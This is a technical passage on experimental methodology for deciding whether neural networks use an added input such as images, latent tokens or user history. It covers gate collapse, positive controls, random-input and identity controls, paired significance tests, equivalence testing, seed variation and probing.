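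The third version also needs some care, because extra weights may help more in one part of a network than in another. Koh's 23-layer generator matches the original in size but might have done better with wider layers instead of more layers. The noise in the fifth version must be new at every pass, as in the brain-to-text controls. Each version also needs several training runs, because the differences between versions are often no larger than those between two runs of the same system.

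In the Inside design, English-German BLEU rose by 2.1 points from the baseline with dropout 0.1 to the system with true context and dropout 0.3. This gain can be roughly divided by cause. Stronger dropout in the plain translator accounts for 1.3 points. Adding a context encoder that processed the same sentence every time brought another 0.6, though the second training stage may account for some of that. Replacing the fixed sentence with the true previous sentence added the remaining 0.2. In the Outside design, that replacement lowered the score by 0.4.

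## Why networks leave an input unread, and how to show that they could read it

A network can ignore a signal that contains useful information. Training changes weights in response to errors, so if the network can already get the right answer from the main input, few errors remain for the signal to correct.

### How training closes a gate

Consider a network that combines its two inputs in a gated sum,

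$$h = a + \lambda b,$$

where $a$ comes from the main input, $b$ from the auxiliary module, and $\lambda$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose $h$ should equal a target $y$, and the loss is $L = \tfrac12(h-y)^2$. Gradient descent adjusts $\lambda$ in the direction opposite to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,b = (h-y)\,b,$$

which is the error signal at $h$ multiplied by $b$. Its average over the examples is

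$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)\,b] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \mathbb{E}[(y-a)\,b].$$

The first term pushes $\lambda$ towards 0. The second keeps it away from 0, but only while $b$ correlates with $y-a$, the part of the target that the main input leaves unexplained. The two terms balance at $\lambda^* = \mathbb{E}[(y-a)b]/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$.

For example, let $y$ and $b$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. Before the main path has learned anything, $a = 0$ and the balance is at $\lambda = 0.6$. When $a = 0.9y$, the balance is at $\lambda = 0.06$. When $a = y$, it is at $\lambda = 0$, so the gate closes even though the signal is as informative about the target as it was at the start.

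Redundancy alone doesn't make a network ignore an input. Network B, which averaged $x$ and an exact copy of it, kept using both because its error had reached zero. A photograph, by contrast, shows much that is irrelevant to translating its caption. In the example, 64% of the variance of $b$ is unrelated to $y$, so an open gate adds a squared error of at least $0.64\lambda^2$, however well the main path adjusts. Training can reduce that error by closing the gate.

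The outcome also depends on which input the network learns from first. A classifier usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which gives each example an error signal of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. At $p = 0.99$ the signal is a fiftieth of its size at $p = 0.5$, so examples that the network already classifies confidently from one feature contribute little to learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one experiment, the researchers brightened all the pictures of dogs and darkened all the pictures of cats. The trained network sorted the pictures by brightness alone, although the whiskers and outlines were still visible. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a slight shift of the training points let a network separate two classes along the horizontal axis, and the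 network then ignored the vertical axis.

*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) extends this idea to networks with two kinds of input, hypothesizing that they come to rely on whichever is faster to learn from. Measurements in *RollingQ* (2025) fit that hypothesis. In networks that process sound and video, the gradients for the less favoured encoder never exceeded those for the favoured one, and both shrank as the loss fell.

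### An image gate that closed

The translator that Wu and colleagues built shows this process in a full-size system. Its text encoder produces a vector of 128 numbers for each word, which together form a matrix $H$. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that had already been trained, supplies the photograph's features, and a learned layer converts them to a vector $e$ of the same length. The gate and the gated sum are

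$$\Lambda = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W e + U H), \qquad H' = H + \Lambda \odot e,$$

where $W$ and $U$ contain learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The decoder then works from $H'$ as an ordinary translator would from $H$.

Wu and colleagues trained this system on Multi30k, a collection of 29,000 English image captions with German and French translations. On the 2016 German test set, the average gate value after training was $4.5\times10^{-21}$. No gate value exceeded $10^{-10}$ on any of the six test sets. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding such a small fraction of $e$ to a number of ordinary size leaves that number unchanged.

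The average gate began slightly above 0.5, fell to about 0.48 after the first pass through the data, and then declined gradually to roughly zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the images were useful early on, when the text encoder still had random weights, and that the text encoder later made them unnecessary. The decline is consistent with the gradient argument. But the starting value is only weak evidence that the network used the images early on, because a gate with small random weights begins near 0.5, the sigmoid of 0, whether or not the images help.

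They also trained this translator and two older designs with Gaussian noise in place of the image features. Across three designs, three test sets and two target languages, the translators trained with noise did better than those trained with real images in 8 of 18 comparisons and worse in the other 10. The noise-trained translators beat the text-only translator in 13 of the 18, and the image-trained ones beat it in 14.

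These gains were small. On the 2016 German test set, the gated translator scored 41.96 BLEU with real images, and the text-only version scored 41.02. Cutting the text-only translator from 49.1 to 2.6 million weights had helped more, raising its score from 38.33 to 41.02, which suggests that overfitting was the main problem. Wu and colleagues attribute the images' benefit to regularization. A text-only translator did as well or better when they tuned its weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

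### Captions with words missing

Equal scores with images and noise could also mean that this design cannot use photographs at all. The image features may lack the necessary detail, or the gate may close before the network has learned to interpret them. A *positive control*, a version of the task that cannot be solved without the signal, can test this by showing whether the experiment can detect use when the signal is needed. Without one, a null result (no difference between signal and substitute) could come from an unnecessary signal, a defective module or an insensitive measurement.

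Wu and colleagues made such a version by masking the frequent content words in the captions, about 45% of all tokens. They then trained and tested several systems on the masked captions. One system, RMMT, retrieves pictures from a collection by comparing them with the sentence.

| System | BLEU | Average gate |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.39 | – |
| Text only, with weight decay | 11.66 | – |
| Gated translator, real images | 14.79 | 0.047 |
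| Gated translator, noise | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| RMMT, real images | 16.67 | 0.011 |
| RMMT, noise | 12.08 | 0.010 |

The gated translator gained 3.4 points from real images and almost nothing from noise. The design can therefore use photographs, and the null result on complete captions probably arose because the images repeated information already in the text. RMMT's larger gain is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues do not state whether it used the masked or the complete sentence to search for pictures. If it used the complete sentence, the choice of pictures could have revealed the missing words.

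With noise, the gate stayed about two thirds as open as with real images, so an open gate does not prove that a network gains anything from its slot. The gate may still have been closing when training stopped. Or, if each caption kept the same noise vector throughout training, the network could have used the vector to memorize the caption.

The size of a gate also depends on the scale of what it multiplies, since halving $\lambda$ and doubling $b$ leaves $h$ unchanged. RMMT had a smaller average gate than the gated translator but a larger gain. In an older system, Wu and colleagues found image vectors so much smaller than the text vectors that the gate values were uninformative. A gate of $10^{-21}$ is much better evidence that the network isn't using the input, because no plausible scale for $b$ could compensate.

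### Is the benchmark to blame?

If a network can use pictures but doesn't, the data may be responsible. *Vision Matters When It Should* (Li, Ataman and Sennrich, 2021) argues this about Multi30k, whose translators worked from the captions without seeing the pictures. German, for example, has different words for an inside wall (*Wand*) and an outside wall (*Mauer*), and the reference translations sometimes contradict the photograph. But Wu and colleagues report that the French translators did see the pictures, and the gate closed for French too. The larger cause is therefore probably that the captions already describe the pictures well.

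To make the pictures necessary, Li and colleagues collected English captions that contain "he", "she" or a related pronoun but no other word that reveals the person's gender. They machine-translated the captions into Turkish and trained networks to translate them back. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so the Turkish text does not show which pronoun is right. The collection has about 1.2 gendered pronouns per sentence, compared with 0.13 in Multi30k.

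The gated translator now chose the right gender in 80.9% of cases, compared with 73.9% for a text-only translator. When the gated translator was given a random picture, its accuracy fell to 64.4%. The training benefit was therefore 7 points and the reliance 16.5. Reliance is larger because a wrong picture can suggest the wrong gender. A second design, which places the image features alongside the text instead of adding them through a gate, gave similar results.

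A positive control for a design must train the network on examples that require the signal, not only test it on them. Li and colleagues also tested the Multi30k-trained networks on Multisense, a set of sentences with ambiguous verbs. The networks scored almost the same with right and wrong pictures, although the right pictures could have resolved the ambiguities. They had not learned to use the pictures, and some of the verb senses were rare or absent in their training data.

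Imankulova, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation*, varied how much the text revealed. Their translators begin before the sentence is complete. They first read a set number of words, and then read one more word for each word they write. Imankulova and colleagues trained a separate network for each starting point and tested it with right and wrong pictures. These are the English-German BLEU scores:

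| Words read before starting | Text only | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.18 | 19.90 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 28.22 | 28.75 | 26.78 |
| 5 | 30.38 | 31.48 | 31.08 |
| 7 | 31.72 | 32.14 | 32.04 |
| Whole sentence | 34.64 | 34.84 | 34.40 |

Reliance fell from 11.7 points with one word to less than half a point with the whole sentence. The null result for whole sentences is more credible because the same design and swap produced a large effect when the text was short. But the training benefit was at most 1.1 points, and part of that may come from the training schedule, since the networks with pictures first trained on text alone and then had a second stage of training.

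In *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023), the main network was already strong, having trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs between English and Indian languages. By the gradient argument, there should have been little error left for pictures to reduce. The researchers damaged the English text by dropping articles, vowels and doubled letters, then fine-tuned and tested the translator. The average gate was 0.000781 with the right pictures and 0.000780 with random ones. Average BLEU on the main test sets was 43.05 when training and testing both used the right pictures, and 43.18 when both used random ones.

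Gain and colleagues object that masking words, as Wu and colleagues did, gives the network an explicit sign that something is missing. Real text seldom marks what is missing. Gain and colleagues' own damaged text is not a positive control, because a translator can often restore a missing vowel from the surrounding letters. The Turkish captions are a better answer to the objection, because *o* is an ordinary word and nothing marks the missing gender.

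### Models that answer without their latent tokens

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four image models (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn) use their latent tokens. During training, each model learned to make its latents resemble *correct latents*, which the developers computed from an intermediate image, usually a crop of the region that mattered for the question.

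At test time, Viveiros and colleagues inserted Gaussian noise, zeros, or latents computed from part of an unrelated image, or skipped the latent stage. They also tried the correct latents. The table shows percent accuracy on VisCoT, a set of image questions that three of the models had trained on. The LanteRn and Monet results are for the versions before reinforcement learning.

| Content of the latent slot | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
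|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own latents | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| Latents from an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Gaussian noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| Slot skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| Correct latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 77 |

Monet's accuracy fell to 41% with zeros, much as Mirage's fell with near-zero values. Monet scored 78% with no latents at all, so the zeros themselves must have disrupted it. On GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, skipping the latents lowered Monet's accuracy from 70.2% to 33.1%, and noise lowered it to 41.7%, but latents from an unrelated image left it at 69.8%. Even for one model, which substitute is harmless can depend on the questions, so there is good reason to try several substitutes.

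Viveiros and colleagues counted a model's own latents as useful only if they significantly outperformed every substitute. None of the 18 combinations of model version and test collection met this standard. Two of the three collections had only 191 and 265 questions, so the tests could have missed a small benefit there, but the third, VisCoT, had 3,000. On a further collection of visual puzzles, Monet scored 36.3% with its own latents and at most 31.1% with a substitute, both below the 38.5% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer.

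The models directed some attention to their latents, but this is weak evidence that the latents supply useful information. In the text that LanteRn wrote just after the latents, 0.46% of its attention went to them. When zeros replaced the latents, 2.23% went to the zeros.

The correct latents barely helped either, so the poor quality of the models' own latents cannot fully explain the null result. Viveiros and colleagues attribute it to the training data, because a latent computed from a crop is a compressed copy of something the main network already sees in full and so offers little that could reduce the remaining error. To check this, they trained one version of LanteRn with the correct latents and another with *pause tokens*, which allow the same number of steps but contain no image information. Both versions scored 79%.

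### An unread slot and a badly filled one

Viveiros and colleagues then made the latents necessary. They blacked out the relevant region in the input image but left it visible in the intermediate image, and retrained LanteRn on these pairs. The retrained model's accuracy was 75% with correct latents, 61% with latents from another image, and 59% with noise, zeros or pause tokens. LanteRn can therefore learn to read its latent slot. It still scored below the 79% it reached with complete images, probably because a few latents cannot preserve everything in the region.

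Their second positive control used shapes like the pieces in *Tetris*. The model sees a shape A, a rotated version B, and a different shape C. It must apply the same rotation to C and choose the result from four options. Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on 4,000 such problems and tested it on 400:

| Content of the latent slot | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct latents | 0.86 |
| The model's own latents | 0.33 |
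| Latents from another problem's intermediate image | 0.30 |
| Noise | 0.26 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |
| Pause tokens (separately trained model) | 0.34 |
| Guessing | 0.25 |

The model clearly reads the slot, since correct latents raise its accuracy to 0.86, but its own latents do no better than pause tokens. In the example that Viveiros and colleagues print, the label on the intermediate image identifies it as C after the required rotation, and C is the answer. Correct latents may therefore reduce the task to matching a shape with one of the options. So the experiment is a good test of whether the model can read latents, but weak evidence that it can reason with them.

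An ordinary random-input control would not have revealed this. Replacing the model's own latents with another problem's lowers accuracy only from 0.33 to 0.30, which is similar to the null results on VisCoT. Inserting the correct content distinguishes two problems. If correct content doesn't help, the network isn't reading the slot or already has the information from elsewhere, and it needs different training data. If correct content helps a great deal but the system's own content doesn't, the network reads the slot but the latents in it are poor, and the system needs a better way of producing them.

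On the shape problems, the latents that LanteRn generated were almost the same from one problem to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. When Viveiros and colleagues ranked all the correct latents by their similarity to a generated one, the matching latent was among the top ten in 2.2% of cases, about what chance would give. Errors that build up from one latent to the next explain only part of the problem. In LVR, the seventh latent had a similarity of 0.430 to the correct one when the model generated the whole sequence, and only 0.478 when it received the correct first six latents.

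Some systems do depend on what they put in the slot. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the question fixed but replaced the model's latents with those it had generated for an adversarial version of the question, one altered to cause mistakes. Accuracy fell from 27.33% to 1.00% for the model CoLaR but only from 24.33% to 23.67% for RoT, which had also kept its accuracy when it received another problem's latents. CoLaR's drop shows that it reads its latents, but doesn't measure how much its normal latents help, because adversarial latents may actively mislead a model.

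### Removing the other routes

Developers can also force a network to use the slot by removing every other route from the signal to the answer. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, first confirmed that several image models hardly depend on their latents. In UniVLR, for example, replacing the latents with any of three substitutes changed accuracy by at most half a point. They then blocked the models' access to the image except through the latents. On V*, a test of fine visual detail, LVR's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 35.6%, even after retraining under this restriction. The base model scored the same 35.6% when it received only the text of the question, so LVR's latents apparently supplied no usable information about the image.

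Park and colleagues designed a model, CVRR, that keeps its accuracy under the restriction. It starts from the hidden states of the question's words at a layer where the main network has already combined them with the image. It updates these states several times using the image, then discards everything else that contains image information before it answers. CVRR scored 81.2% on V*. A version retrained without this repeated use of the image scored 12 points lower.

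CVRR relies on its latents by design because the other routes are blocked, but training it this way did not clearly improve its answers. The same base model, fine-tuned on the same data in the ordinary way, scored 80.6% on V*, which differs from CVRR's score by only one of the 191 questions.

### Designing a positive control

A useful positive control keeps the design, the kind of substitute and the score the same as in the main experiment, and changes only how much the task requires the signal. It should also match the size of the effect that the experimenter hopes to detect. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the test items require the signal, and using it raises the success rate on those items from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The overall score then rises by

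$$q\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

If 2% of the sentences are ambiguous and the signal raises accuracy on them from 50% to 100%, overall accuracy rises by one point. On 1,000 sentences at about 80% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 1.3 points, so the experiment could easily miss a network that uses the signal perfectly. A positive control in which every item requires the signal would still show a large effect and give false reassurance. Reporting accuracy on the ambiguous sentences separately avoids this dilution.

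A positive control would also have helped with the EEG decoders that scored equally well on noise. Their null result does not show whether the recordings lacked readable information about the words or the decoders could not extract it. An experimenter could add a different artificial pattern for each common word to the 840 numbers that represent it, then retrain a decoder. If the decoder still scored no better than on noise, even with a strong pattern, the problem would be in the decoder or the test. If it succeeded, the experimenter could weaken the pattern step by step to find the faintest one the decoder can read. The original null result would then be evidence that the real recordings contain no pattern of that kind and strength.

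## What identical outputs and equal scores each show

When an experimenter replaces the signal and reports that nothing changed, they may mean any of three results, each of which supports a different conclusion. The outputs may have been identical to the last bit, they may have differed while the average score stayed equal, or the score may have changed by an amount that chance could explain.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions with the real signal and then again with noise. The noise turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy is the same in both runs, so the network's measured reliance on the slot is zero. But the network is sensitive to the slot's content, which affected at least a fifth of the answers.

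Small disturbances to a network often cause such balanced changes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a model that chooses one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version got six fewer right than the original, because 436 answers went from right to wrong and 430 did the reverse.

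Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why losses and gains balance, even though a right answer to a four-option question can change to three wrong options and a wrong answer to only one right one. Wrong answers are more often close calls, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers to a set of exam questions changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

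Noise in a slot could change answers in the same way when the network is nearly undecided. The 200 changed answers therefore show that the slot's content reaches the output, but not that the network gets useful information from it. If switching from one draw of noise to another changes about as many answers as switching from the real signal to noise, the number of changes is no evidence that the real signal is special.

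### Outputs identical to the last bit

An experimenter who wants to claim that the slot had no effect should compare the network's scores for each possible answer, because the scores can change while the chosen answer stays the same. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server running an 8-bit version of the smaller Clef model, 5 of 2,400 decisions changed, but only 15% of the records kept exactly the same scores.

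If every score is identical, training may have reduced the slot's influence to zero, as in the image translator whose gate closed. Low numerical precision can also hide a small contribution. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, adding 0.003 to 1 gives exactly 1. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether a contribution was rounded away.

A module may also never have left its starting state. Engineers often initialize an added module so that it has no effect, which lets training begin from the intact main network. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, adds the product of two small trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

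$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the usual LoRA initialization, in which $A$ is random and $B$ is all zeros. Until training changes $B$, the module doesn't change the network's output. So the module will seem to have no effect if someone evaluates an untrained copy by mistake or leaves its weights out of the list of parameters to train.

Some starting values prevent learning altogether. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, gave a language model information about a user's reading history through a gated branch,

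$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,W_{\text{out}}\,c,$$

where $h$ is the model's hidden state, $c$ comes from the history, and $\alpha$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are trainable. Writing $G$ for the gradient of the loss at $h'$, the gradients of the two trainable parts are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{out}}} = \tanh(\alpha)\,G c^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \big(1-\tanh^2\alpha\big)\,G^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\,c.$$

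If $\alpha$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ both start at zero, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent can never change either one and the branch contributes nothing. Romanova and colleagues started $\alpha$ at 1.5 in their main experiments, which makes $\tanh(\alpha)$ about 0.91 and lets $W_{\text{out}}$ learn immediately. In a separate experiment, they confirmed that starting both at zero blocks learning in the branch, and found that a parallel route can hide the failure. In their system, this route is a set of eight vectors computed from the history and placed before the text, which can learn normally and raise the score even though the branch contributes nothing.

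LoRA fails in the same way if $A$ and $B$ are both zero, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) points out. *ABBA-Adapters* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a module multiplies two LoRA products entry by entry. If each product starts in the usual way, with $B$ at zero, every gradient in the module is zero.

A zero gradient at the first step can be normal. In ordinary LoRA, $A$ receives no gradient until $B$ moves away from zero, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves a general version for modules that start behind a closed gate. The engineer should therefore check again after some training.

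Programming errors can also make outputs identical. The code may compute the module's output but never pass it to the main network. It may replace a photograph with noise and then reload the original before the module runs. An evaluation program may cache answers by question text alone, so that it returns the old answer when only the photograph has changed.

Three checks can distinguish these causes. The experimenter can test whether the module's output changes with the signal, compute the gradient at the slot (the derivative of the network's output with respect to the values entering there), or put an extreme value directly into the slot. A huge number may work for the third check, but NaN ("not a number", the value computers use for undefined results) is better. Because $0 \times \text{NaN}$ is NaN, it passes through a gate of exactly zero but cannot cross a missing connection.

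| Cause of identical outputs | Module's output when the signal changes | Gradient at the slot | Result of NaN in the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at or near zero | Changes | Zero or tiny | NaN |
| Module's last layer still all zeros | Stays at zero | Normal | NaN |
| Module not connected | Changes | None | Normal output |
| Substitute overwritten before the module | Stays the same, but not zero | Normal | NaN |
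| Stored answers | Module does not run | Normal in a fresh run | Normal output |

The NaN test shows only that a connection exists, and it can miss that connection if the code filters out invalid values. The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the slot's content. Neither check shows whether training closed a gate or never opened it, so the experimenter also needs the gate's value from the start of training. The image translator's gate started about half open, so training closed it.

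Of these causes, only a gate or weight that training reduced to zero shows something about what the network learned. If the module was untrained or disconnected, the control does not test whether the design could use the signal. If the noise was overwritten or the evaluation reused stored answers, the network never received the noise. Stored answers cannot explain the EEG decoder whose scores matched to two decimals, because its word error rate differed slightly between EEG and noise.

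### Changes that the slot did not cause

The opposite error is to conclude that the slot caused changes that would have happened anyway. Language models often pick words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard maths and programming problems. Both runs were right or both were wrong on only 31 of them.

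Turning off the random choice does not guarantee identical outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In bfloat16, $(256+1)+1$ is 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down, while $256+(1+1)$ is 258. Servers process requests in batches, and the hardware may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a computation can therefore repeat exactly for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request joins. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that hosted models give varying answers mainly because server load, and thus batch size, varies.

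Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Running the same command again changed whether the model's answer was right on 1.3% of the questions, and using different software or hardware changed this on 2.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points.

Input length can also affect a model's arithmetic. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small language model on single sequences and on batches, and recorded the gap between the scores of its top two tokens. With sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at about 54% of steps, but batches of 32 never did. With 512 tokens, no batch size changed it. A control that removes the latent tokens also shortens the sequence, so some answers could change because of the arithmetic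 alone.

These disturbances are tiny, and few of them change a token. In one test of 32,640 steps, batching changed the top token 62 times, always where the two leading scores were almost tied. But each token affects everything written after it. On grade-school maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere when the batch size changed from 1 to 32.

The remedy is to repeat the run on unchanged input and count the changes in output. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this an identity control. They ran every sequence alone twice before putting it in a batch. No token changed in the repeat, so they could attribute the later changes to batching.

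In a random-input control, the repeat should match the noise run in everything except the substitution, including the batches and any server restart. Suppose the repeat changes 13 of 1,000 verdicts. If noise changes 15, there is no sign that the slot matters, whereas 100 would be clear evidence that it does. One repeat may not be enough. Blagojevich and Sunderland started a 4-bit version of Clef three times with identical settings, and pairs of runs differed on between 4 and 22 of 2,400 decisions.

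### How precisely two scores can be compared

A difference that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the test to detect. Such a result is informative only if the margin of error is small, and that margin depends heavily on whether the experimenter compares the runs item by item.

Let $D_i$ be 1 if the network gets item $i$ right only with the real signal, −1 if it gets the item right only with the substitute, and 0 if the verdict is the same. The average of $D_i$ is the difference in accuracy, $d$. If a fraction $p$ of the $N$ verdicts change, the standard error of that difference is

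$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p-d^2}{N}}.$$

If two runs on 1,000 items have the same accuracy but their verdicts differ on 5% of the items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{0.05/1000} = 0.71$ points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or ±1.4 points. If the experimenter knows only that each run scored about 80%, they have to treat the runs as independent samples. The standard error is then $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2/1000} = 1.79$ points, and the interval is ±3.5 points.

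| Comparison on 1,000 items | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% of verdicts changed | ±1.4 points | ±1.2 points |
| Paired, 20% of verdicts changed | ±2.8 points | ±2.3 points |
| Unpaired, both runs at about 80% | ±3.5 points | ±2.9 points |

Pairing helps because most items are easy or hard in both runs, so their difficulty cancels out of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended such question-level comparisons for language models. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the items whose verdict changed. If the substitute makes no difference to accuracy, losses and gains should be equally likely. Readers can do this test themselves if an author reports both counts, but not from the two accuracy figures alone.

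Pairing alone may not reveal a signal that rarely matters. In the earlier example of ambiguous sentences, 2% of the items required the signal and half of those failed without it. On 1,000 items, that is 10 lost answers, or 1 percentage point. If no other verdict changes, there are 10 losses and no gains, a split so one-sided that chance would produce it only about once in 500 experiments. But noise usually changes other answers too. If it causes 20 unrelated losses and 20 unrelated gains, the totals are 30 losses and 20 gains. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about 20% of experiments, so this result would not be good evidence of the real loss. With the same proportions, the experimenter would need about 3,900 items for an 80% chance of detecting it.

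If the model picks words at random, the experimenter can also reduce the unrelated changes by averaging several answers to each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest significant difference between two typical models on a set of 164 programming problems. It was 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired comparison with averaging.

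### Testing for equivalence

An experimenter who wants to claim that two scores are practically equal needs a different test, called an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless there is enough evidence against it. At the usual 5% error level, the experimenter can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one against a loss and one against a gain, each at 5%.

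Suppose the margin is 2 points and 5% of 1,000 verdicts change. The 90% interval extends $1.645 \times 0.71 = 1.16$ points on either side, so the test succeeds only if the observed difference is smaller than $2 - 1.16 = 0.84$ points. Even if the true difference is zero, this happens only about 76% of the time.

The 30 losses and 20 gains give a difference of 1 point in favour of the real signal, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to +2.16. That experiment was too small to show either a loss or equivalence. In the opening example, with 100 losses and 100 gains, the observed difference is zero, but the interval of ±2.3 still exceeds the 2-point margin. The unpaired comparison could not establish equivalence within 2 points whatever its result, because its interval is ±2.9.

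The experimenter must choose a margin that suits the purpose of the experiment, and must do so before seeing the results. Kaplan, for example, had a language model rate answers on a seven-point scale and fixed the margin at 0.3 points in advance. A margin of 2 points of accuracy may suit an engineer deciding whether an encoder is worth adding, but it is too wide for someone looking for a signal that matters on 2% of items, because a real loss of 1 point would count as equivalent.

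### Differences between training runs

These intervals describe one trained network, or one pair of networks, on a sample of items. Training benefit is a property of a training method, and retraining the same design from a different random seed gives a different network. To estimate training benefit, the experimenter needs more training runs, because adding test items does not reduce the variation between seeds.

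In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment with two training runs for each of two methods. The methods' average detection scores were within 0.006 of each other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent. They calculated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of passing this test with two runs per method. It would have needed about twelve runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the methods were exactly equal.

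Even with a fixed seed, rounding differences can build up during training. When Romanova and colleagues retrained one version of their system with the same seed, its accuracy changed from 74.45% to 73.46%. They therefore trained their main system on three seeds with reading histories and three without. The histories improved accuracy by 2.06, 2.12 and 2.62 points. These three differences alone give a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.0 points, which accounts for variation from retraining but not from sampling different users. A single pair of runs would have given no estimate of the variation from retraining.

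### Test sets for the cases that matter

Testing only the items that require the signal can be more informative than enlarging the whole test set. In the 2% example, accuracy on the 20 relevant items falls by 50 points, and the unrelated changes would affect only about one of them. A set of several hundred such items would give a much more precise estimate. The pronoun test for context-aware translators is based on this idea.

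Romanova and colleagues' system assigned news articles to categories. Hiding the user's history from the trained network lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall, but the effect was uneven. Accuracy fell by 9.7 points on the 850 articles whose category also appeared in the user's history, and rose by 0.7 points on the other 755.

The experimenter should select items by a rule that doesn't depend on the networks' answers, such as whether a sentence contains an ambiguous pronoun. Selecting items whose answers changed from right to wrong would guarantee a large apparent effect, even if the slot were disconnected and the changes came from rounding.

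## How input replacement compares with interpretability tests

A random-input control replaces the signal fed to the added module with random input and compares the network's output before and after. Interpretability researchers instead study the network's *activations*, the values it computes between input and output. The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions even when both are sound, because activations can contain information that never affects the output, or that affects it without improving the score.

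### Probing for information

*Probing* tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the network on many labelled examples, records the activations at one point, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. For an image-aided translator, the label might be whether the photograph shows spectacles or drinking glasses.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In the translator whose image gate closed during training, a probe placed just before the gate could still recognise the spectacles, even though replacing the photograph with noise would not change the translation. Similarly, DLR-SFT's latent tokens contained correct arithmetic steps that the model hardly needed.

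A probe can also miss information that the network does use. Suppose two activations are each randomly 1 or −1, and the correct answer is their product. A network that multiplies them is always right, and replacing either one with noise would reduce its accuracy to chance. But a linear probe, which thresholds a weighted sum, gets at most three of the four combinations right.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have computed the labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. If a large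 probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and a small one scores 95% and 70%, their selectivities are 5 and 25 points, so the small probe is better evidence about the activations.

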